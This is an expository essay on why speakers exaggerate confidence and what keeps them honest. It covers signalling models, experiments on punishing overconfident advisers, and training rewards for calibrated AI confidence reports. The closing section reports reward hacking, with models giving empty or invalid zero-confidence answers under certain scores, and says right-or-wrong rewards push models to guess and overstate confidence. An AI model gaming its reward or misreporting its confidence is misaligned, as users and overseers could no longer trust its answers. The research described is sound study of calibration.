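Each wrong answer is three times as likely from the inflating adviser (30% against 10%), so it triples the odds that she is inflating. Each right answer is a little less likely from her (70% against 90%), so it multiplies those odds by 7/9. If she is inflating, 20 claims will typically include 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The odds are then

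3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ = 729 × 0.0297 ≈ 22 to 1

It therefore takes about 20 outcomes on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. Smaller exaggerations take far longer to expose:

| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Approximate number of outcomes needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 3 |
| 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 37 |
| 90% | 80% | 67 |
| 90% | 85% | 245 |

Claims of complete certainty are the easiest to expose, because a single mistake disproves them. Someone who wants to exaggerate safely should claim less than complete certainty.

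The delay greatly weakens the threat of lost trust. Suppose the adviser makes one checkable claim a week, and the client drops her after 20 weeks. With d = 0.9, inflating every week until then is worth 8.8 to her today, while the trust she loses afterwards is worth 0.6. If the client could check ten claims a week, he would expose her in about two weeks. If inflating still brought her 1 a week in total, she would then gain 1.9 and lose about 4.1. Reputation should therefore work better for weather forecasters, who can be checked every day, than for people who predict wars.

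The client could speed things up by dropping the adviser after a single mistake, but that would also punish her for honest mistakes. Suppose she is 90% sure in most weeks and says so, but considers saying 90% in a week when she is only 70% sure. Inflating would give her a 30% chance of losing his trust, which would be enough to deter her if the future were worth 4.5 to her. But she also has a 10% chance of losing his trust in each honest week, which reduces the future's value to 2.4. Her expected loss from inflating is then 0.7, less than the gain of 1, so she inflates. Lachmann and colleagues make a related point about sparrows. If birds often misread one another's bibs, harsh punishment leads to damaging fights even when every bib is honest.

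Rich and Zollman suggest a rule that doesn't depend on outcomes at all. In their model, a chick can beg for food whether or not it is hungry, and the parent never learns which it was. The parent does know how often the chick begs, and stops responding if it begs too often. Suppose the chick is hungry 30% of the time:

- If the parent tolerates begging 30% of the time, the chick does best to beg only when hungry.
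- If the parent tolerates 40%, the chick also begs on one in seven of the occasions when it isn't hungry.
- If the parent tolerates only 20%, the chick stays silent on a third of the occasions when it is hungry.

A client could ignore any adviser who says "certain" too often. This would keep an adviser honest if she gains more from being believed when she is right than when she is wrong, just as a hungry chick gains more from food than a well-fed one does. It wouldn't work for a salesman who earns the same commission whether or not the product is good, because he has no reason to save "certain" for the claims he is surest of. The client would also need to know how often the adviser has good grounds for certainty, because an expert should be certain more often than a novice.

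### Who checks, and who punishes?

Checking takes effort, and most of the benefit may go to other people. Suppose 20 people rely on the same adviser, each would gain 1 unit if she stayed honest, and checking her record takes effort equivalent to losing 5 units. The group would gain 20 units from a check, but anyone who did it alone would end up 4 units worse off, so everyone would prefer to leave it to someone else.

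If a listener checks claims only to protect himself, some dishonesty has to persist for him to keep checking. If all speakers were honest, he would stop, and they would then start to inflate their claims. For example, if the effort of a check is a tenth as bad for him as believing an inflated claim, checking is worthwhile only when at least 10% of claims are inflated.

Gossip makes checking faster. If ten clients each see two outcomes a year, each would need at least about ten years to expose the adviser alone, but together they can do it in one. Lachmann and colleagues note that language lets people share information about who is reliable, and so helps provide the enforcement it needs. However, gossip is also easy to fake, and a rival adviser has an obvious motive to spread false reports.

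People punish claims that harm them rather than inaccuracy itself, which leaves speakers free to understate their confidence. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles per gallon. The buyer may sue him, hit him or ruin his reputation if he claims 30, but is unlikely to be angry if he claims 10, which is just as false.

Suing or fighting a dealer who has already been paid may cost the buyer more than he can recover. Lachmann and colleagues admit they don't explain why such enforcement would be evolutionarily stable. In the network simulations by Li and colleagues, by contrast, punishment happened automatically, so nobody bore the burden of punishing.

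Ceasing to trust someone is easier to explain, since it protects the listener, but it may be a milder penalty than the one assumed in the repeated game. An adviser who says 90% and is right 70% of the time is still useful to a client who would otherwise be guessing. Once the client knows her record, he does better to subtract 20 points from her stated confidence than to stop listening. She then loses the benefit of exaggerating but keeps her job, so she has less to fear from being caught.

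### Confidence as a commitment

Speakers can also make punishment easier by accepting responsibility in advance. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) propose that speakers do this when they express confidence. A confident speaker invites people to rely on her and accepts a larger loss, to her reputation or otherwise, if she turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think so" is less persuasive but risks a smaller loss.

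Suppose listeners respond to an adviser's words as follows:

| What she says | Her gain from being believed | Her loss if she is wrong | Best choice if her private confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 50% |
| "I think so" | 0.5 | 1 | 50% to 87.5% |
| "I'm certain" | 1 | 5 | Above 87.5% |

If her private confidence is 80%, saying "I think so" is worth 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 to her, and saying "I'm certain" is worth 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. At 95%, they are worth 0.45 and 0.75. Listeners can therefore take "certain" to mean a private confidence above 87.5%, even though she would always like them to believe her. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, her reports would convey no information if she wanted to be believed regardless of the truth.

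Saying "I'm certain" takes no more effort than saying "I think so", but a less sure speaker loses more by saying it, on average. This meets the condition for a costly signal even if the speaker's own bad decisions do them no harm. Even an honest adviser who is rightly 95% sure loses 0.25 on average, because one claim in twenty turns out to be wrong.

Vullioud and colleagues derived two further predictions and tested them in experiments. A speaker people believed because she was confident should lose trust if she turns out to be wrong. She should also lose more trust than a speaker people believed for another reason, such as competence, because the other speaker had not staked her reputation in the same way.

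The theory leaves open what the speaker is responsible for. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, compare two witnesses. One confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because she has an identical twin. The other identifies the right passenger by luck, since she had her back to him the whole time. Only the first witness should lose trust if witnesses are answerable for accuracy, and only the second if they are answerable for having good evidence.

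Judging people by their evidence would solve much of the detection problem. Listeners wouldn't have to wait for 20 outcomes to see that the second witness had no grounds for confidence. It would also avoid penalizing speakers who were well informed but unlucky. But listeners must be able to judge the evidence, and they often rely on a speaker's confidence because they can't.

Speakers may also sound confident without taking responsibility for what they say. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, start from the idea that speakers who commit more to a message lose more if it is unreliable, and ask which features of language signal commitment. Pozzi and Mazzarella note that someone who only hints at a claim can later deny having meant it, and that people treat gestures and posture as less binding than words. A salesman who speaks in a firm voice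 but words his claims vaguely may therefore persuade customers while giving them little to hold against him.

The linguist Daiki Matsumoto argues that grammar came to express commitment at the latest stage in the evolution of syntax, letting our ancestors mark that they were liable for the truth of what they said. But anyone can use such a marker, so it makes people more honest only if listeners punish those who use it falsely.

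Even perfect enforcement can't correct private confidence, and neither can a proper scoring rule. Suppose the adviser sincerely overrates her accuracy by 10 points. She will say "I'm certain" when her real chance of being right is 80%, and earn nothing on average, when saying "I think so" would have earned her an average of 0.3.

She can learn from such losses only if she finds out about them. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, distinguish "kind" environments, where feedback is prompt and complete, from "wicked" ones, where it may be delayed, missing or misleading. For example, a manager who is sure she can spot bad job applicants never sees how the people she rejected would have performed, so she can't correct her confidence. Her colleagues don't see it either, so they can't hold her to account for it.

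### Learning what "sure" means

A listener can accuse an adviser of exaggerating only if the two agree on what her words mean. If "sure" could mean anything from 60% to 95%, an adviser who is right 70% of the time can say she meant 70%. Shea, Heyes, Frith and their colleagues argue that people learn what such words mean from one another.

Heyes and colleagues divide the skill into three parts. People have to tell uncertainty apart from other feelings, such as fear. They have to work out what the feeling implies, for instance that an exam question may be a trap if it seems too easy. And they need words, numbers or gestures to express it. Other people can help with all three. A coach may tell a nervous athlete that she is excited, not unprepared, and a parent may ask a child "Are you sure?" while they stack bricks together.

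Shea and colleagues set out how the effects of genetic and cultural selection should differ. If genetic selection shaped the skill, it should vary little between cultures and develop early without teaching. Heyes and colleagues cite several findings that fit cultural learning better:

- Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Brain imaging suggests that this isn't only a difference in manners.
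- Groups who make joint decisions in the laboratory quickly develop a common way of expressing confidence, and those who coordinate better are more accurate.
- Feedback on people's confidence in a visual task also improved their calibration in a memory task.

Heyes and colleagues cite twin studies that found that genes contribute to how confident people tend to be. They also acknowledge that there is more evidence for cultural learning than for cultural selection, in which better ways of judging confidence spread because more people copy them.

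Learned conventions explain how two strangers can work out a code in an hour, which is too fast for genetic selection. They also explain how people understand "85%", since percentages were invented too recently for anyone to have evolved an instinct for what they mean. Cultural learning also explains how arbitrary words such as "certain" and "sure" could acquire an order that most speakers of a language accept.

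A shared scale for reporting confidence is as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker, because a liar needs to know which word will make listeners think she is 95% sure. Heyes and colleagues argue that a skilled person benefits from teaching the skill to others in her group, because they make decisions together. That holds for partners with a common goal but not for a salesman and his customer. The psychologist Hugo Mercier, in *Strategically Communicating Minds*, argues that any theory that a mental ability serves communication must take account of the different incentives of the senders and receivers of signals.

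Cultural learning could help explain honesty if people also learn that exaggerating is wrong. Suppose the weekly adviser grew up with this norm, and guilt makes inflating a claim worth 0.8 to her instead of 1. Her client now has to catch only 18% of inflated claims to keep her honest, instead of 22%, so the 20% detection rate that was too low before is enough. A norm could therefore keep people honest where reputation alone is slightly too weak.

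But people can learn to exaggerate in the same way. Heyes and colleagues mention that drama schools and debating societies teach people to act confidently. If ambitious people copy whoever is most successful, and those who exaggerate their confidence usually go unpunished, imitation will spread exaggeration instead of honesty.

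## Do people punish overconfident speakers?

People punish overconfident speakers when they can see that a definite claim was wrong. They punish them much less when the exaggeration is small, when checking takes effort, or when the speaker looked confident without making a specific claim. Speakers can therefore easily avoid the reputational penalties that could keep them honest.

### When listeners see the mistake

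Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested how errors affect the credibility of confident and unconfident witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

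The mistake had no bearing on the accident, but it showed how far each witness's confidence could be trusted. Someone who was certain about her morning and got it wrong may be just as wrong about the crash, while someone who admitted she was unsure seems to know when she might be mistaken. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney came to a similar conclusion in 2008, after two experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses. They found that whom people believed depended on whether the witness's confidence matched her accuracy, rather than on either one alone.

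Punishing overconfident speakers seems to be an adult skill. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which children aged five and six considered how confident and how accurate an informant was, but only adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Vullioud and colleagues, who treat confidence as a commitment, also conclude that misplaced confidence backfires.

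Participants in the witness experiments lost nothing by believing the wrong person, but those in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) could improve their chances of winning $100 by guessing more accurately. The 184 participants, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, an invented adviser named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was that it was right. Participants could then revise their guess before learning the true weight.

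Each participant had the same adviser throughout. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time. At the end, participants rated how competent, reliable and trustworthy he was.

| Adviser | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% sure | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% sure | 3.67 | 2.84 |

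Confidence raised an adviser's rating by 0.33 if he was right and lowered it by 0.61 if he was wrong. On these figures, sounding confident raises an adviser's expected rating only if his chance of being right is above about 65%.

People thought less of an adviser who had been confidently wrong, but he influenced their later guesses about as much as one who had been tentatively wrong. Participants saw five more photographs, for which advisers gave a weight range without saying how sure they were. People moved their guesses 84% of the way towards the advice if the adviser had been right before, and 54% of the way if he had been wrong. Whether he had sounded confident earlier made no clear difference.

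### Smaller exaggerations

The overconfident advisers in this experiment were easy to detect. A calibrated adviser who was 95% sure each time would have only about a one in three million chance of being wrong five times in a row.

People may even reward milder exaggeration. Sah and colleagues contrast their results with a 2004 experiment by Price and Stone, in which two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. The advisers made identical predictions and were right in 18 of 24 cases, but one stated confidence 15 percentage points higher than the other. Participants preferred the more confident adviser, even though they saw the outcomes.

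Suppose the moderate adviser said 75% every time, in line with his record, and the other said 90%. After 24 outcomes, a listener who started with no opinion should put the odds at about 9 to 1 that the second adviser was exaggerating. But she would have to keep a tally. If she judged each prediction separately, the bolder adviser would look better 18 times out of 24, because 90% is closer to the truth than 75% whenever a prediction comes true.

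The Brier score corrects for this by penalizing large misses heavily. The bolder adviser's penalty is 0.01 in each of the 18 good rounds and 0.81 in each of the six bad ones, compared with 0.06 and 0.56 for the moderate adviser. The bolder adviser's average is 0.21, which is worse than the moderate adviser's 0.19, so a listener who just counts the rounds each adviser won will choose the worse forecaster.

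Listeners can also read too much into a single outcome. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani studied people who wanted evaluators to think them well informed. The evaluators compared each report with the actual outcome and overreacted to its accuracy, which penalizes honest speakers for bad luck. Many reports were truthful even when a false one would have served the reporter better.

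### When checking takes effort

In their second experiment, Sah and colleagues varied how easily 377 people, again mostly students, could find out whether the adviser was right about each of five photographs. One group learned how accurate the advice was after each photograph, and another never learned. A third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when they could earn at most two tickets from each.

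The table gives the average distance that participants moved towards the advice, where 100% means adopting it completely.

| Feedback on the adviser | Adviser about 95% sure | Adviser about 30% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

The gap in the first row could easily be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Confidence clearly increased an adviser's influence only when people had no feedback or had to pay for it.

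People without feedback were more cautious in rating confident advisers than in following them. They gave these advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 that people with free feedback gave to confident advisers who were always right. Yet they followed their advisers just as closely.

Participants also checked confident advisers less. Those with an unconfident adviser bought feedback for 32% of the photographs, while those with a confident one bought it for 13%. Perhaps they saw little point in paying to check advice they already meant to follow.

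Sounding sure therefore lowers the chance of getting caught, which gives speakers a second reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example of a weekly adviser, the client had to catch 22% of inflated claims to keep her honest. If every check exposed an inflated claim, checking 32% of the time would deter her, but checking 13% of the time would not. In practice, checks rarely show so quickly whether a claim was inflated.

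People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 42% of the way towards an unconfident adviser's. Those who bought it at least once moved 67% and 68% of the way, respectively. The feedback may have stopped them from relying on confidence, but they chose whether to buy it, so they may have been less swayed by confidence to begin with.

### When there is no claim to check

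Other experiments seem to show that people reward overconfidence even after they learn of it. Ronay and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Cameron Anderson and colleagues that linked overconfidence to higher status among peers, in both short-lived and long-standing groups. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore followed up in 2013 with three studies. Some measured people's natural overconfidence, and others used actors' posture and tone of voice to convey confidence. Group members gave confident people higher status at first. When they later got clear information about everyone's performance, they did not rank overconfident people below those who had judged themselves accurately.

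Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that the experiments where people punished overconfidence used explicit statements of confidence, while those that found no punishment mostly used a confident manner. They proposed that a confident manner is easier to disown, because a loud voice doesn't show exactly how sure the speaker was, or of what.

To test this, they had people choose a partner for a task such as guessing emotions from photographs of faces. The partner's score would count towards the participant's chance of winning a cash prize. Some participants read statements in which a confident candidate said he had done better than most people in a practice round, and a cautious one said he had probably scored below average. Others saw the candidates talk about unrelated things, such as where they came from, in a confident or timid manner.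 Participants then learned that both candidates had done equally badly or, in the in-person version, that both had been average.

The table shows how many chose the confident candidate before and after learning the scores.

| Version | Participants | Confident statement | Confident manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male candidates | 444 | 68%, then 40% | 69%, then 67% |
| Male candidates, guessing ages | 201 | 59%, then 36% | 69%, then 66% |
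| Female candidates | 311 | 69%, then 38% | 71%, then 66% |
| Male candidates, manner shown in person | 256 | 60%, then 37% | 66%, then 65% |

Most participants preferred the candidate who made a confident statement until they saw the scores, and then most of them switched to the cautious candidate. When the candidate conveyed confidence through manner instead, seeing the scores barely reduced that candidate's appeal.

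However, much of this difference came from how people treated the cautious candidates. In the first version, participants also rated each candidate from 1 to 6. After the scores came out, the rating of the candidate who had boasted in writing fell by 1.59 points, and that of the candidate who had only acted confident fell by 1.30. The rating of the candidate who had written that he probably did badly did not fall, while that of the candidate who had only acted timid fell by 0.62. The cautious candidates therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gap between statements and manner. Their share was about 85% with female candidates and 40% in the version with in-person meetings.

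The modest writer's prediction came true. Explicit statements expose overconfident speakers, but they also let cautious speakers show that they knew their limits. A speaker who expresses caution only through a timid manner gets no such credit, so she looks both unsure and incompetent.

People do hold a confident manner against someone once they know what he was confident about. The earlier candidates with a confident manner never mentioned the task, so they may not have been overconfident about it. Tenney and colleagues addressed this with a further experiment, in which 536 participants (after exclusions) watched the same videos of two men answering questions on a tablet, one briskly and one hesitantly. Some participants believed that the men were doing the emotion test, and others that they were rating products. The confident man's support fell from 83% to 47% in the first group, but only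 from 77% to 63% in the second.

Denials also work better for people who have made no explicit claim. In an experiment with 462 participants, two candidates scored poorly and then said they had never been confident of doing well. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the believability of this denial at 3.63 for the candidate who had only acted confident and 2.33 for the one who had boasted in writing.

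In another experiment, 302 students judged two advisers, one confident and one cautious, who each made one good business decision and one bad one. The confident adviser's standing fell more relative to the cautious one's when participants had heard the advisers announce their decisions than when they had watched the same videos without sound. Participants who watched without sound still noticed his confidence, rating him surer of his decisions than the cautious adviser by 4.91 to 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6.

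None of this shows that people would give anything up to punish someone for exaggerating. The two candidates had the same practice score, so rejecting the boastful one probably didn't reduce a participant's chance of the prize. Rejecting him didn't protect her either, because all she needed from her partner was a good score, and she would never have to rely on his confidence. A juror or a patient has more at stake in knowing whose certainty to trust, but may also have to accept an overconfident expert who is better than the alternatives.

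### Having someone else to ask

Disapproval hurts a speaker more when listeners can turn to someone else. Participants in the weight-guessing experiments had only one adviser, and they knew he had seen a full-length photograph, so it made some sense to use his estimates even after five bad answers in a row. Tenney and colleagues gave participants two candidates to choose from, so a modest fall in one candidate's rating could lose him the job.

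For example, suppose listeners rate a confident adviser at 4 and a cautious one at 3, then catch the confident one exaggerating and lower his rating to 2.5. If they can choose only one adviser, they switch to the cautious one, but if the confident one is the only adviser available, they just follow him a little less closely. No experiment here varied the number of advisers while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation comes from comparing quite different tasks.

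Competition helps only if rivals' records are visible too. Ronay and colleagues note that companies tend to choose overconfident chief executives, although research links such executives to investments that destroy value and to fraudulent financial reporting. They argue that ancestral conditions restrained overconfidence, and that social mobility and the way modern organisations hold people to account have made it harder to control. Someone who changes employers every few years can leave before anyone discovers his mistakes, and his new colleagues may know only how he comes across.

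### Suspicion without a track record

Some listeners distrust extreme confidence before they have seen any mistakes. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sports results.

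The reflective participants no longer marked highly confident forecasters down when the situation suggested that the outcome was predictable. This is sensible, since a forecaster who is 95% sure that a champion will beat a beginner is probably right, but anyone that sure of next month's share prices probably doesn't understand markets.

Forecasters also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser could gain by lowering his average confidence if he also varied it more. It is reasonable to look for varied confidence, since a forecaster who always gives the same number is little help, but it is easy to fake. An adviser who says 60% and 90% at random will look discerning until someone compares the two sets of predictions and finds that they come true equally often.

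Exaggeration can therefore backfire immediately with a reflective audience, even if nobody keeps records of the adviser's accuracy. But the adviser has to know his audience, because the same claim of 95% confidence that puts off a reflective client will impress a less reflective one.

### What speakers do

Speakers adjust their exaggeration to how much influence they have. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Uri Hertz and colleagues had each participant compete with another adviser for a client who was looking for a reward in a black or a white urn. Each round, the client first chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the reward was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and gave a confidence from 1 to 5. Everyone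 then saw what was inside the urn the chosen adviser had named.

Three groups of 58, 29 and 32 people played against a computer that controlled both the client and the rival. On the whole they overstated the evidence, and they did so more when the client had chosen the rival. They exaggerated most when they had the better record but the client was ignoring them. A fourth group of 48 people played in threes, with real people in every role, and exaggeration again peaked when the client passed over the better adviser.

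This roughly fits the logic of reputation, because an ignored adviser has little trust to lose and may win the client back with a bold prediction that comes true. The adjustment was small, however. The general tendency to overstate was 1.56 between-participant standard deviations, while the difference between being ignored and being chosen was only 0.28. Some of the general tendency may also have been sincere, because participants saw the grid so briefly that they may have misjudged it.

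About a third of participants tended to do the opposite, becoming more confident when the client chose them. They tended to have a greater fear of others' disapproval, although the correlation was weak (0.25, among the 69 who filled in a questionnaire). For them, losing a client seems to have been a reason to express less confidence.

People can exaggerate to look good even when they have no rival. Palmeira and Heath cite work by Alex Van Zant that traces advisers' overconfidence to self-promotion. The four studies in *Pride before the fall* (2017) suggest that concern for reputation can also make people cling to their mistakes. Overconfident people were more likely to increase their commitment to a course of action when they decided in public, but not when they decided in private. The last two studies, with 108 and 380 participants, supported the explanation that overconfident people were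 protecting their reputations.

The threat of punishment can therefore discourage people from making bold claims, but it can also lead someone who has already made one in public to defend it, because backing down would show everyone that she was wrong. A listener who wants honest reports may do better to make it easy to back down, for example by not thinking less of an adviser who lowers her estimate when new evidence arrives.

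### How overconfidence spreads

People's confidence also depends on those around them. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who see others overrate themselves begin to do the same. The opposite was also plausible, because people often become more submissive in response to an assertive person.

Across six studies, overconfidence spread from person to person. When researchers randomly paired people to work together, the partners came to overrate their own rank by similar amounts. In a controlled experiment, seeing overconfident peers made participants more overconfident. The effect carried over to other tasks and lasted for days. It also passed through intermediaries, so one person's overconfidence could affect someone they had never met. People didn't report being aware of the effect.

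Earlier evidence was harder to interpret. In a 1993 experiment by Paese and Kinnaly, people became surer of their answers after seeing an overconfident peer's answers, but many had copied them, so they may just have trusted the peer. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people how they ranked against others.

Members of an overconfident team will probably find it harder to notice when one of them exaggerates, and someone who reports her doubts honestly may seem less able than her colleagues. Cheng and colleagues give the energy company Enron as an example of an overconfident culture. A former employee recalled that people there thought they were smarter than everybody else, and the company took growing risks until it collapsed. By contrast, !Kung hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari play down the size of their kills and compete to tell stories of their own misfortunes.

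The researchers did not try to establish why overconfidence spreads. People may imitate those who seem successful, follow whatever is common in their group or fear disapproval if they stand out. Fear of disapproval would mean that some groups punish modesty instead of exaggeration. Participants picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group, which could help explain why neighbouring teams or firms can have very different habits.

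## Which training rewards would keep an AI system's confidence reports calibrated?

Training can make an AI system's confidence reports well calibrated if it scores both the answer and the stated probability. One suitable reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated probability. In experiments, this reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on questions like those used in training and roughly halved it on unfamiliar ones. Most training for reasoning has rewarded only right answers, and leading models in 2026 still often state much more confidence than their results justify.

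In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. A program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the designers intended that behaviour. Selection by payoff works in much the same way. For arithmetic, factual questions and many programming tasks, the program can compute the reward by checking the answer.

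### Scoring only right and wrong

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a language model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under such scoring "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

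If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model reports 20% or 100% confidence, training gives the model no reason to match its reports to its accuracy. The reports can then settle at any level of confidence.

Models may lose some calibration during reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because a model that was systematically too sure could predict better by becoming less sure. They reprint charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showing that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

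Public tests create the same incentive as training. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but may have given less than it would for a fair answer containing false claims. A developer who wants to top these rankings has to build a model that guesses.

Anthropic's comparison of two of its models shows that the choice of score can change which one ranks higher. On factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It would have ranked higher on a test that counted only right answers, but its net score was slightly lower.

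### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers can make silence worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. With a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then gains points on average by answering only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

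Kalai and colleagues propose adding this rule to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in each question's instructions. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which appears to be a slip, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.) Stating the threshold means one model can do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough to meet it. When the threshold is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one may each do better on different tests, and developers can argue about which test is fair.

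A single threshold gives little information about how sure a model is. At t = 0.75, a model answers the same way whether it is 76% or 99% likely to be right. Asking the same question at several thresholds narrows the range. For example, a well-trained model that answers at 0.75 but declines at 0.9 is between 75% and 90% sure.

### Scoring the stated probability

A reward can also apply to the probability directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a probability q with each answer and subtract the Brier score, which is the squared gap between q and the outcome:

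- A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)².
- A wrong answer earns −q².

If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the best report is the true chance of being right. These are the rewards for an answer that is 70% likely to be right:

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
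|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The highest average reward an answer can get is p², where p is its probability of being right, so the reward also favors accuracy. An answer that is 70% likely to be right can average up to 0.49, compared with 0.25 for one that is 50% likely to be right.

This reward amounts to testing the model under the penalty rule at every threshold at once. Suppose every score under that rule is multiplied by 1 − t, so that a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. If the threshold t is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its stated probability is higher than t, its average score is exactly half this reward.

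One weakness is that p² rises slowly when p is small. Improving from a 10% to a 20% chance of being right adds only 0.03, while improving from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under right-or-wrong scoring, each improvement adds 0.1. The combined reward could therefore slow learning on very hard questions, although it has reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiments so far.

The reward must include a point for being right. If it were only the negative Brier score, a model that was 70% likely to be right and reported that confidence would average −0.21. It could get the maximum score of zero by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

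Some proper scoring rules fail as replacements for the Brier score. The logarithmic score rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Adding 1 point for a right answer can't always make up for that penalty. A model that is 50% likely to be right, and reports 50% confidence, averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. Trying to answer correctly scores better only when the chance of success is above about 65%.

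Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and well calibrated. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The logarithmic score didn't cause this collapse on ordinary factual questions, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models also exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets.

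### What happened in training

The main experiment by Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They trained one version with the right-or-wrong reward and another with the Brier reward. They also paired the first version with a separate model that learned to predict when that version's answers were right.

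To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets, which covered subjects including mathematics, science and trivia.

| Version | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar questions: right | Unfamiliar questions: calibration error |
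|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus separate predictor | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

A model that stated 100% confidence every time and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of 37 points. The version trained with the right-or-wrong reward nearly did this, since almost all of its reports were between 90% and 100%. But the model was already very overconfident before this training, so the reward mostly failed to correct the problem. On unfamiliar questions, the reward seems to have made the problem slightly worse, because calibration error rose by 6 points while accuracy hardly changed.

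Some of the Brier version's advantage may come from practice in reporting confidence, because the researchers asked the version with the right-or-wrong reward for a probability only when they tested it.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than asking the model to reflect on its doubts. When the researchers told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 9 points even when they told it to skip that analysis. The Brier reward also cut the error on mathematics problems from 26 to 10 points. It improved calibration in two other small models too, though one still had an error of 23 points on HotpotQA.

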